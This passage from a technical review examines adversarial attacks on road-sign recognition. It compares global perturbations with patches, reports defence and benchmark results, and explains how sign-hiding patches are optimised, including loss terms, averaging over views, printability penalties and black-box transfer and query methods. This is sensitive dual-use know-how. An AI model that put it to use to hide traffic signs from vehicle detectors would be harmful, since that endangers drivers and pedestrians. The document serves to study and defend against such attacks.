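Karmon and colleagues tested this explanation and doubt it. They took images that a patch had caused the model to misclassify and calculated which pixels would have to change to restore the right label. If the patch had captured the network's attention, most of those pixels should have been inside it. In some images many were outside, and in a few almost none were inside. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the calculation finds the easiest way to correct the label, which may not involve the pixels that caused the error. The paper also shows only a handful of such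 images.

Brown and colleagues expected that a detector would report their patch as a toaster and leave the rest of the scene unaffected, in which case a patch beside a sign could not hide it. The robot car experiment by Chahe and colleagues suggests that this was too optimistic, because a screen on one vehicle changed how a detector labelled a nearby sign. But the high success rates of corner patches come from classifiers, which give the whole image one label, so they are weak evidence of whether a patch far from a sign would affect a detector.

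### Does training against global perturbations protect against stickers?

The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the right label for each attacked image. These attacks are usually global perturbations, and Brown and colleagues suspected that training on them might not help against patches. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*.

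They trained a small classifier on cropped pictures of 16 kinds of American sign. The attack simulated the stickers of Eykholt's group on 40 pictures of stop signs, and the attacker had white-box access. Besides adversarial training, they tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The table gives results for the best version of each method against the longest attack:

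| Method | Stop signs read correctly, no stickers | Stop signs read correctly, with stickers | Accuracy on all signs, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 25% | 98.69% |
| Training against global perturbations | 97.5% | 42.5% | 96.95% |
| Randomised smoothing | 100% | 62.5% | 98.22% |
| Training against rectangles | 100% | 90.5% | 92.51% |

A model trained against global perturbations read 7 more of the 40 stickered signs correctly than an undefended model, but it still misread 23. The training worked well against the attack it was designed for. When the researchers applied global perturbations of 8/255 to signs of all kinds, the undefended model got 24.65% right and the trained model 86.76%. The training added 62 percentage points against global perturbations but only 17.5 against stickers. The two tests used different sets of signs, so the comparison is not exact, but the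 gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

Wu and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the poor result. Resistance to small perturbations might be too hard for a model to learn, or small perturbations might be the wrong thing to train on if the threat is a sticker. The good result against global noise supports the second reason.

So they trained on something closer to a sticker, which they call a rectangular occlusion attack. The attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with whatever pattern does the most harm. Because computing the best pattern for every position would take too long, the method first slides a plain grey rectangle over the picture to find where it does the most damage, then computes a pattern only for that place. The last row of the table shows the result of training on these images. The training images never included the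 actual stickers, which were several small rectangles in fixed places, yet the model still classified about nine in ten attacked stop signs correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by about 6 percentage points. A faster search for the position reduced that loss to about 3 points, with 84% of the attacked stop signs still classified correctly.

A second experiment used universal patches like those of Brown and colleagues, on signs and on faces. These are the shares of images that the models still classified correctly:

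| Images and share covered by the patch | No defence | Trained against global perturbations | Trained against rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, 5% | 75.87% | 86.93% | 90.68% |
| Signs, 20% | 33.10% | 51.13% | 72.30% |
| Faces, 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 98.72% |
| Faces, 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% |

On signs, training against global perturbations gave useful protection, and against the smaller patch it worked almost as well as training on rectangles. On faces, against the smaller patch, it made the model do much worse than no defence. Protection against global noise can therefore carry over to patches, but not reliably. The tests used digital stickers on a classifier, so they don't cover hiding a sign.

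*PBCAT* (2025), a later study of detectors, supports a more favourable view of global training. It found that training against L-infinity perturbations also made detectors more robust to physically realisable attacks, which that training wasn't designed to counter. The paper's own method, which includes patches in training, did better still. It improved detection accuracy by 29.7% against AdvTexture, an attack that covers a surface with an adversarial texture. That result is for detecting people, so it doesn't settle the question for signs, where the pattern and the object are both much smaller in the image.

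Together the two studies suggest that there is some carry-over, but it is limited. A defender worried about stickers still does better to train on something like stickers. Shua and colleagues, who redesigned signs to make them harder to attack, defended against one type of attacker at a time and knew of no defence that covered both.

### Both attacks on the same driving models

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) tested both kinds of attack on four planners. Each planner takes camera images, scores every path in a fixed list and chooses the path with the highest score. No later step checks whether that path is safe, so an attack succeeds if it gives a dangerous path the highest score.

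The global attack changed the front camera's image by at most 8/255 and computed a new perturbation for each frame. The patch attack pasted a single computed patch onto pictures of nearby vehicles, covering about half of the box around the vehicle, and used the same patch in every scene. Both attackers had white-box access. The figures are the shares of scenarios in which the planner caused a collision:

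| Planner | Global test: no attack | Global test: attacked | Patch test: no attack | Patch test: random patch | Patch test: computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.99% | 38.42% | 1.30% | 2.15% | 13.56% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.28% | 50.65% | 9.34% | 9.24% | 10.68% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.51% | 45.04% | 2.59% | 2.60% | 9.12% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.90% | 25.82% | 0.69% | 0.73% | 2.90% |

The collision rates without an attack differ between the two tests, so the scenes can't have been identical, and it is safer to compare the increases than the final rates. For DiffusionDrive, the global attack added about 37 percentage points and the patch about 12. For GTRS-DP, the global attack added 39 and the patch just over 1. The random patches had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the computed pattern caused the extra collisions, at least for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug.

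The global attacker got a fresh perturbation for every frame, while the patch attacker had to make one pattern work everywhere. Bouzidi and colleagues give this as the reason for the gap, so the results don't show that global perturbations are inherently three or more times as powerful. A fair test of the constraint alone would compare two reusable attacks or two attacks tailored to each frame.

Raising the limit on how much each pixel can change also seems to help a global attacker very little beyond a certain point. In a separate test on GTRS-Aug, the collision rate rose from 30.38% at a limit of 2/255 to 50.63% at 8/255, but only to 54.43% at 32/255.

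The patch is the weaker attack, but it is the relevant one for someone on the road because it doesn't require control of the camera feed. The experiment shows that the same planner can be vulnerable to both classes of attack, to very different degrees. But the patches were only simulated, and they were placed on vehicles to change the planned path, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a patch hides a sign.

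### Do the borderline cases undo the distinction?

Some attacks fall between the two classes. A translucent film on the lens blends its colours with the scene instead of replacing it, so its mask has values between 0 and 1. Like a global perturbation, it can affect a large part of every image, but it is also a physical object that works across scenes, like a patch.

Whether a poster that covers a whole sign counts as a patch or a global perturbation depends on the model. The poster fills nearly all of a classifier's cropped image. But a sign 40 pixels wide takes up less than 0.1% of a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so for a detector even a full-size poster is a very small patch. Patch sizes given as percentages therefore aren't comparable between studies of classifiers and studies of detectors. A patch that covers 5% of a cropped sign would cover well under 0.01% of that frame. Wu and colleagues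 rule out posters because people would find a covered sign highly suspicious, whereas they would take a few stickers for vandalism.

A low-contrast patch can be limited in both area and amplitude. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) adds small-amplitude noise only inside a mask. With both limits, the attacker can change the image much less. If a 20 by 20 region changes by no more than 8/255, the L2 size of the change is at most about 1.1, compared with 6.96 for the global perturbation and 34.6 for the unrestricted patch. Brown and colleagues made a related compromise by requiring patches to stay close to a chosen picture, such as a tie-dye pattern. These disguised patches kept much of their effect but needed more space. According to Karmon and colleagues, they had to cover about 35% of the image to match an undisguised patch that covered 10%.

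An image can also contain both kinds of disturbance. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) added random noise to images with adversarial patches. One classifier's accuracy fell from 76.08% on clean images to 29.78% with a patch, and to 3.40% with a patch and one common type of noise. The noise was not adversarial, and some of the extra loss would come from the noise alone. Still, real cameras add noise, so testing patches on noise-free images may overstate a model's robustness.

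Given such cases, one can argue that there is only one class of attack. Modas and colleagues' general definition of an adversarial attack requires that the changed input lead to a different decision, remain a valid signal, and differ from the original by less than some limit on distortion. Global perturbations and patches both fit this definition. The rectangular occlusion attack has one setting for the size of the rectangle and another for how far the values inside may change. Enlarging the rectangle to fill the image and lowering the second setting to 8/255 turns it into the ordinary global attack.

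This is mathematically correct, but the definition leaves open how to measure distortion, and that choice decides which images the attacker may submit. Under a measure that counts all faint noise as a small distortion, a black-and-white sticker is a large one. Under a measure that ignores everything inside a small region, the sticker is a small distortion and faint noise across the whole image is a large one. A developer therefore can't use the shared definition to predict how a model trained under one measure will behave under another. Wu and colleagues had to test this by experiment, and they found that the protection was poor for stop signs.

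When Peng and colleagues had a network reconstruct attacked images, the errors clustered in one place after a patch attack but spread across the image after a global one. The difference was clear enough for their defence to tell the attacks apart. Lens films and faint patches would presumably produce errors between these two patterns, so a defence that sorts attacks into two groups could handle them badly.

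## How is a patch that hides a sign computed?

An attacker with white-box access computes a patch much as a developer trains a model, but adjusts the patch instead of the model's internal weights. The attacker defines a loss, a number that is high while the detector still finds the sign, and changes the patch in small steps to lower it. At each step, a program pastes the current patch onto pictures of the sign, runs the detector and calculates the gradient, which gives, for each colour value in the patch, how much the loss would change if that value rose slightly. The program then changes each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

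Most published methods follow this loop. They differ mainly in what goes into the loss and in which pictures the program uses.

### Why hiding needs a different loss

Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), the method behind the early stop sign stickers, was an attack on classifiers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) picked a wrong label, such as a 45 mph speed limit, and used a loss that measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. A classifier outputs probabilities that add up to 1, so raising the wrong label's probability leaves less for the others.

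A detector gives a separate list for each of its many boxes, and an attacker who wants the sign to vanish has no wrong label to aim for. When Eykholt and colleagues extended RP2 to detectors in 2018, they replaced the loss with the highest stop sign probability anywhere in the output:

J(x) = the maximum of P(s, b, "stop sign") over all grid cells s and boxes b

Here x is a picture containing the patched sign, and P is the probability that box b in cell s contains a stop sign. If the highest probability across all boxes and cells is below the detection threshold, the model does not detect the sign.

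Suppose the three best boxes around a sign have values of 0.86, 0.70 and 0.30, and the threshold is 0.25 (these numbers are invented). Lowering the first box to 0.10 doesn't hide the sign, because the second box is still above the threshold. But the second box now has the highest value, so the next steps lower that one. This continues until all three are below 0.25.

This loss doesn't depend on what else the detector reports, whereas a misclassification attack has to make another label score highest. Since a low box confidence hides a sign just as well as a low class probability, Zhao and colleagues put both into the loss as separate terms.

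### One-stage and two-stage detectors

A one-stage detector like YOLO outputs all the scores the attacker needs in a single pass, as a fixed-length list, so the gradient can reach any box directly.

Faster R-CNN is more awkward, because the list of regions that its first stage proposes can change whenever the patch changes. One sign usually lies inside several proposed regions of different sizes and shapes, and a correct label for any of them can be enough to report it. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, therefore attacked all the regions at once by averaging the loss over them:

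(1/m) × the sum of L(region i, y′) over the m proposed regions

L measures how far the second stage's answer for a region is from y′, the label the attacker wants.

The detector also discards surplus regions before labelling the rest. This step has no useful gradient because it either keeps a region or drops it. A tiny change to the patch usually doesn't affect which regions are kept, but occasionally changes the selection suddenly. To work around this, Chen and colleagues reran the first stage each time they updated the patch, then treated the surviving regions as fixed while they improved the patch against the second stage. They found this approximation good enough. They did not directly optimize the patch to stop the first stage from proposing the sign, although that would also hide it.

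ShapeShifter was designed to change a stop sign's label. Two of its patterns were meant to make the detector label the sign "person" and "sports ball", and a third to make it report anything other than a stop sign. But it often hid the sign instead. In the drive-by test of the third pattern, the detector reported nothing around the sign in 361 of 367 frames. A likely reason is that the pattern lowered the stop sign's score without raising any other label's score above the reporting threshold.

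These patterns cover far more of the sign than a sticker would. Chen and colleagues first tried to keep the altered sign numerically close to a real one, but with that approach, patterns strong enough to survive printing made the sign hard for people to read. They instead changed the whole red area and left the white letters untouched.

### Averaging over distance, angle and light

A pattern on a real sign has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, as Lu and colleagues pointed out. The usual way to achieve this is expectation over transformation, a technique that Athalye's group developed for attacks on classifiers. The attacker minimises the average loss over many random views of the patch instead of the loss for one view:

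minimise over p: the average of J(t(p)) over random transformations t

Each transformation t might shrink the patched sign, rotate it, darken it or move it elsewhere in the picture. The program can't average over every possible view, so it uses a new, small random sample at each step.

This example uses invented scores to show the effect of the averaging. Pattern A was computed at 25 metres only, and pattern B at a range of distances. Each score is the detector's highest stop sign score, and the threshold is again 0.25.

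| Distance (invented example) | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 25 m | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 35 m | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Pattern A hides the sign much better than pattern B at 25 metres, but the detector finds the sign at the other two distances. Pattern B hides the sign at all three distances, though only by a small margin. An attacker who tested only at 25 metres would choose A, while one who averaged the loss over all three distances would choose B.

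A low average loss does not guarantee that the sign stays hidden for the whole approach. A third pattern with scores of 0.50, 0.02 and 0.02 would average 0.18, slightly better than B's, yet the detector would find the sign at 15 metres, about where a car at 30 mph has to start braking.

An attacker can expect a pattern to survive only the changes they simulated. ShapeShifter did poorly at an angle of 60 degrees, which Chen and colleagues attributed to not simulating the distortion of a sideways view. The first patterns that Eykholt's group made for detectors failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the group added random positions and rotations to the simulation.

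Researchers disagree about how much to rely on simulation. In the original RP2, Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated changes with real photographs of a sign at different distances, angles and light levels, reasoning that simulation alone may miss physical effects. For detectors, the same group simulated rotation and position instead, because aligning a patch precisely with the sign in each real photograph was too complicated. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some driving studies also simulate the camera's blur and resolution, which seems sensible because distant signs occupy so few pixels.

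### Printable colours and smooth patterns

The procedure so far may produce colours that no printer can reproduce. RP2 discourages them with a non-printability score, which comes from earlier research on spectacle frames that fool face recognition. For each colour in the patch, the program measures the distance to every colour on a list of printable ones and multiplies these distances together. The product is zero if the colour is on the list. The patch's score is the sum of these products. Zhao and colleagues used a simpler rule that capped the saturation of every pixel, because they had found that printers reproduce dull colours more faithfully than vivid ones.

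Another penalty, called total variation, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Eykholt and colleagues calculate it by adding up the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. In a row of four pixels that are either black (0) or white (1), the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. From twice the distance, the camera might merge each pair of pixels into one. The first row would then become 0.5, 0.5, a uniform grey, while the second would become 0, 1 and keep its contrast. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) add in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that natural images tend to change gradually, so a smooth pattern looks more plausible.

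The original RP2 limited the overall size of the change instead. In the group's first experiments on detectors, this produced pixelated patterns that worked less well as the camera moved away, and switching to total variation extended the range. The full objective for hiding a stop sign is then:

minimise over d: λ × TV(M·d) + NPS(M·d) + the average of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)) over pictures i

- d is the change to the sign's colours, and the mask M restricts it to the outline of the stickers, so M·d is what the attacker prints.
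- TV is the total variation and NPS the non-printability score. The weight λ sets how much smoothness counts.
- xᵢ is one picture of the sign, and Tᵢ moves and turns the stickers in the same way as the sign in that picture.
- J is the hiding loss, the highest stop sign probability in any box.

These terms conflict. A sticker in one flat, printable colour would have a total variation and a non-printability score of zero, but it would affect the detector only by covering part of the sign. The features that make a patch adversarial raise the other two terms, and the attacker accepts that increase only when the change to the patch still lowers J.

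The mask, which sets where on the sign the patch can go, also matters. Working with classifiers, Eykholt and colleagues noticed that some areas of a sign are more vulnerable than others. They first computed a sparse pattern over the whole sign, then placed their stickers where the changes were concentrated.

### Realistic scenes and hidden layers

The attack that Zhao and colleagues presented at a computer security conference in 2019, often shortened to SIB after its title, was meant to work at longer distances and wider angles than RP2 and ShapeShifter. Its hiding loss for a single view is:

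α × C + β × p + c / F

C is the box confidence, p is the probability of "stop sign", and α, β and c are weights. F measures how much the patch changes the values around the sign in the detector's hidden layers, which do the intermediate calculations between the image and the final scores. To compute F, the program runs the detector on the same picture with a clean sign and with the patched sign, then compares the hidden values. Because F is in the denominator, lowering the loss means making this difference larger. This is meant to disturb the sign's features early, so that less of the original information reaches the layers that produce the final scores.

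The other main change was to the pictures used to compute the patch. Zhao and colleagues found that a stop sign was easier to hide indoors than outdoors, and easier without its pole than with it, which suggests that detectors learn a sign's usual surroundings as well as the sign. Random backgrounds may therefore leave out the road scenes where a sign is harder to hide. The group collected road scenes through an image search and placed the patched sign where a sign would normally stand, at a plausible size and angle. If a scene already contained a stop sign, they replaced it with the patched one.

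The more realistic scenes seem to have helped more than the hidden-layer term. With the camera facing the sign at 5 to 25 metres, the scenes raised the share of frames in which YOLO v3 missed the sign from 31% to 53%, and adding the hidden-layer term raised it to 60%. The order may have influenced these gains, since the group tested the hidden-layer term only on top of the realistic scenes. SIB also nests a pattern for short distances inside one for long distances, but only for appearing attacks.

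All three methods attacked general-purpose detectors, for which a stop sign is one of many kinds of object. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), known as FTE, attacked a traffic-sign detector, which is a more relevant target because a car's software has to distinguish many signs. According to the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues, it attacks YOLOv5 with data from TT100K, a Chinese dataset with 221 classes of sign. The survey lists FTE as a black-box attack that covers both finding signs and classifying them, and describes its method as "cross-domain conversion".

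### Patches that look natural

Patches computed pixel by pixel often look like coloured noise, which may attract attention. One remedy is to let a generative model draw the patch. Such a model, G, turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and the attacker searches for a good z instead of choosing the pixels directly:

minimise over z: detector loss for G(z) + λ × TV(G(z))

The gradient passes back through the detector and the generator to the generator's input z, while the weights of both models stay fixed. D'Urso and colleagues used this approach, which comes from Hu's group, to make patches starting from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear. Their detector loss penalises high confidence in the stop sign.

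The generator limits the search to pictures it can draw, which makes the patch look more natural but leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from. The computed pattern may then add little to the effect of covering the sign. D'Urso and colleagues tested their patches with a small robot car at distances of up to 0.9 metres. At 0.6 metres, a large plain black square lowered the detector's confidence more than any of the three computed patches of the same size. At 0.3 metres, the computed patches did better than plain squares, so the pattern has an effect only under some conditions.

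An older method, PS-GAN, also uses a generative network. Its stickers resemble graffiti, and it places them using a map of the model's attention. Zhao and colleagues instead controlled the shape, colour or motif of their stickers directly, for example by adding a term for a chosen colour. Red stickers would be the least noticeable on a stop sign, but outdoors they were much less effective than the other styles, probably because they differed too little from the sign.

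*The Outline of Deception*, from December 2025, confines the pattern to the sign's edge. A segmentation model, which traces the outline of objects, finds that edge, and the method keeps only a thin ring along it. A network then fills the ring, using samples of the sign's own texture as a starting point. It trains on this loss:

attack term + λ₁ × colour term + g × λ₂ × texture term

The attack term is the model's score for the correct sign, averaged over random rotations, sizes and lighting. The colour and texture terms penalise a ring that differs from its surroundings. The factor g is close to 0 when the colours are very different and rises towards 1 as they converge, on the assumption that people notice a texture mismatch only when the colours match.

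This method attacks classifiers of cropped signs, so it makes them misclassify a sign but doesn't hide it from a detector. In principle, an attacker could replace the attack term with a detector's highest stop sign score, but it is doubtful that such a thin ring could hide the sign. The ring covers less than a tenth of the cropped picture on average. On a sign 40 pixels wide, it would be roughly one pixel thick, and the camera would blur it into the background.

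### Computing a patch without the model

An attacker who doesn't have the detector's weights can't calculate its gradient, but can use the gradient of another model, called a surrogate, in a transfer attack. The surrogate may be a public detector or a model the attacker trains to imitate the target. To train one, the attacker shows the target many pictures and uses its answers as labels. Pavlitska and colleagues credit Papernot's group with the first attack on sign classifiers that used a surrogate trained this way.

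*The Outline of Deception* calls transfer inefficient and unreliable. Following the gradient changes the patch in whatever way lowers the surrogate's score. Some changes will exploit weaknesses that many detectors share, such as reliance on the red octagon, and others will exploit quirks of how the surrogate was trained. The loss doesn't distinguish between them, so the patch overfits the surrogate, just as pattern A overfitted one distance.

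In ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues ran other detectors on their 15 indoor photographs of the "sports ball" sign. One version of Faster R-CNN missed the stop sign in all 15, while another, which uses a different network to extract image features, found it in all 15. Both versions had the same two-stage design and were trained on COCO, so an attacker who knew only the type of detector in a car could not tell whether a patch would work on it.

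Zhao and colleagues calculated each step from the average gradient over many different views, which they say reduces overfitting to particular scenes and makes the patch less dependent on the model. Their patches transferred to other detectors far better when the surrogate was Faster R-CNN than when it was YOLO v3, perhaps partly because two of the other detectors were also two-stage designs. D'Urso and colleagues had an easier case, since they computed their patches on a medium-sized YOLOv5 and tested them on a smaller one trained on the same images. An attacker would rarely have the manufacturer's training data.

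*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) computes altered speed limit signs for black-box attacks, using improved random transformations to make them robust. The attacks are meant to make a commercial system misread a sign, so the paper contains little about hiding one.

Instead of using a surrogate, the attacker can query the target model itself. If the model returns a score, the attacker can change the patch slightly and see whether the score falls. Testing each colour value separately is slow, because a patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 values and every step would take more than a thousand queries. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation needs only two queries per step. It randomly moves every value up or down at once and queries the model, then makes the opposite changes to the original patch and queries again. It uses the difference between the two scores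 to estimate the slope in that direction. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors partly cancel out over many steps.

Random search doesn't need a gradient. The square attack, which Li's group adapted for traffic signs, changes square blocks at random positions and keeps the changes that help hide the sign. An attacker can reduce the search much further by using an ordinary sticker and varying only its position and angle. This leaves three numbers to find instead of 1,200, but the attacker can then no longer design the pattern.

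Most of the query-based research in Pavlitska and colleagues' survey concerns classifiers, and some of it was done only in simulation. Woitschek's group, for instance, tested its attacks under 1,000 simulated transformations. A production car's dashboard icon would give an attacker little information for a query-based search. If a change to the patch lowers the detector's score from 0.86 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.25, the icon stays the same, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped.

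## How well do printed patches work on research models?

Two groups posted papers about printed stop signs in July 2017 and reached opposite conclusions. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that makers of autonomous cars had little to fear, because a moving camera sees a sign from many distances and angles and a pattern fools the model from only a few of them. Eykholt and colleagues filmed a stickered stop sign as they drove towards it, and a classifier misread the sign in most frames. Both results can be true because the groups used different attacks on different kinds of model.

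### The dispute of 2017

Lu and colleagues tried to hide stop signs from YOLO. They cropped the signs out of 100 photographs and altered each crop with three standard attacks. One changes the picture in a single large step, one takes many smaller steps, and one (L-BFGS) searches for the smallest change that works. They printed the crops on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A4 paper is 21 cm wide, so these distances correspond to about 1.8 and 5.4 metres for a 30-inch sign. The table shows how often YOLO found the sign:

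| Printed sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Single step | 57% | 29% |
| Many steps | 29% | 27% |
| Smallest change | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres, YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones, which Lu and colleagues took as evidence that distance destroys the pattern. But YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so even a perfect attack could have lowered the detection rate by only 28 percentage points. At 0.5 metres, where YOLO worked better, the many-step pattern cut the detection rate by more than half.

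Some patterns worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues made 30 more sets of prints with patterns computed against a sign classifier. YOLO found the signs with the single-step pattern in 47% of photographs at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% for unaltered signs. The researchers thought the effect grew with distance because these patterns were coarser and so easier to make out from further away.

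For a more realistic test, they fixed larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. At 30 mph, this rate would give only four or five frames between 45 and 15 metres. YOLO once labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames but read it correctly in the rest, which they put down to ordinary error. They gave no detection rates for the drives. They also acknowledged that their attack was not ideal, since it tried to change everything in YOLO's output rather than only the stop sign's score.

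None of these attacks averaged over different views of the sign, so the experiment shows only that patterns made without regard to distance don't reliably hide it. Lu and colleagues left open whether a pattern could work from most viewpoints.

Eykholt and colleagues had designed their patterns to do that. They photographed altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they put a phone in a car, started recording about 76 metres away, drove at up to 20 mph and used every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly and gave the altered sign the wrong label the attacker wanted.

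| Pattern | Classifier's training data | Wrong label sought | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | – |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs, with American stop signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

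With 15 photographs per pattern, a single photograph changes the success rate by almost 7 percentage points. The graffiti stickers failed in five photographs, all taken within about 3 metres of the sign, where a car would already be at the stop line.

These results showed that a single pattern could keep working despite large changes in distance and angle, which Lu and colleagues had doubted. But the signs were misread rather than hidden, and the researchers had cropped each image to the sign by hand. In October, Lu and colleagues objected to that cropping and showed that two ordinary detectors still found the same signs.

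Eykholt and colleagues also tested the black and white stickers with less careful cropping. One classifier gave the attacker's intended label 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time. For the other classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%. The stickers therefore didn't depend on a perfect crop, though this still wasn't a test of a detector.

### The first signs that detectors missed

By December 2017 both groups had fooled detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) describes physical objects that fooled YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but only with large changes. Eykholt's group described stickers and a full-size printed sign to attack YOLO in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), and published frame counts in 2018.

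In that later experiment, Eykholt and colleagues computed a poster and a pair of rectangular stickers with white-box access to YOLO v2. They filmed the altered signs and then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos as a transfer test. They counted the frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

| Altered sign | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
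| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

A printed pattern did make the detector lose the sign here, so the claim that none could was wrong. The evidence that such patterns are a threat on the road is much weaker. Every recording began about 9 metres from the sign, but a car travelling at 30 mph has to start braking about 15 metres away. Outdoors, Faster R-CNN still found the stickered sign in four frames out of five.

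The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was out of the frame. Those frames lower the success rate but hardly matter for driving, because the car has almost passed the sign by then. The result tables also don't include a detection rate for an unaltered sign, so the pattern may not have caused some of the missed detections.

### Patches on thousands of real signs

Printing and filming signs is slow, so physical tests usually involve only a few. Simulations can cover thousands, but many paste a flat, bright patch onto a picture and ignore the light in the scene. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that falls between physical tests and simulations. It uses real street photographs and renders patches to match each sign. It contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street scenes from around the world.

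The dataset already included labels showing which pixels belonged to each sign. A program traced the sign's outline, fitted a polygon or an ellipse to it, and checked the shape against a classifier's prediction. It then used four points on the outline to calculate how to tilt and stretch a flat patch to lie on the sign's surface. For triangles, which provide only three points, it used a simpler transformation. The researchers checked all the results by eye and corrected the errors.

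They matched the lighting with a simple formula:

patch in the scene = α × original patch + β

Here α sets the contrast and β the brightness, and the program estimates both from the real sign's pixels. Suppose a sign in shade has pixel values from 0.2 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1 (invented numbers). Then α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, so black in the patch becomes 0.2, white becomes 0.5, and the pattern keeps 30% of its original contrast.

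To check the rendering, the group photographed 11 signs in four scenes, each with and without a real printed patch, and compared the printed patches with rendered ones. The chosen rendering method reproduced brightness with a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test only measured appearance, so it doesn't show that a detector would miss a sign as often with a printed patch as with a rendered one.

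The attacker had white-box access and computed one patch for each class of sign. In a simplified version of the benchmark, with 11 classes based on shape and size, Hingun and colleagues compared the real photographs with a conventional simulation, which pastes a synthetic sign onto random backgrounds. A success meant that the detector had found the sign without the patch but missed or misread it with the patch. In each cell, the first figure is from the conventional simulation and the second from the realistic benchmark:

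| Patch size | Share of a 36-inch stop sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 inches | 9% | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10 by 20 inches | 19% | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 37% | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100.0% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The conventional simulation overstated success by 29 to 50 percentage points for the smallest patch and by 13 to 18 points for the largest. The sign classes that were easiest to attack in the simulation were often not the easiest in real photographs. Lighting was a major reason for the mismatch, since leaving out the lighting adjustment raised success by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

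The full benchmark has 100 classes of sign, and patches did less damage there. The smallest patch raised the share of missed or misread signs by 11 to 18 points, and the largest by 46 to 54. This is surprising, because the full version also counts it as an error when a detector confuses two speed limits, while the simplified version puts all round signs in one class. A likely reason is that the attacker had only 5 pictures from which to compute each patch, compared with 50 in the simplified version. If so, the lower figures partly reflect an attacker with little data. (The paper's text gives a smaller effect for the simplified version than its own table does; the figures here are from the table.)

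Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. That is fair for a 10-inch patch, but less so for the largest ones, which fooled all three detectors on more than 80% of signs in the simplified version. They point out that the early stickers by Eykholt's group were about as large as their largest patches, which would explain the high success rates in 2018. But patches that large hide over a third of a stop sign, and the main results include no plain patches of the same size to show how much of the effect comes from the pattern.

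### Two recent tests

Distance still mattered in physical tests in 2026. D'Urso and colleagues put natural-looking patches on a small stop sign in front of a stationary robot car and recorded YOLOv5's confidence for 15 seconds at a time. They tried three patch sizes, five distances and three positions on the sign. The next table shows the change in average confidence. Each cell gives the mean for the three computed patches, then the mean for plain white and black squares.

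| Distance | Confidence without a patch | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.18 / +0.01 | −0.30 / −0.20 | −0.35 / −0.25 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.01 / +0.01 | −0.16 / −0.07 | −0.30 / −0.25 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | 0.00 / −0.01 | −0.03 / −0.03 | −0.11 / −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | +0.02 / 0.00 | 0.00 / −0.05 | −0.08 / −0.10 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.01 / −0.02 | −0.01 / −0.02 | −0.01 / −0.05 |

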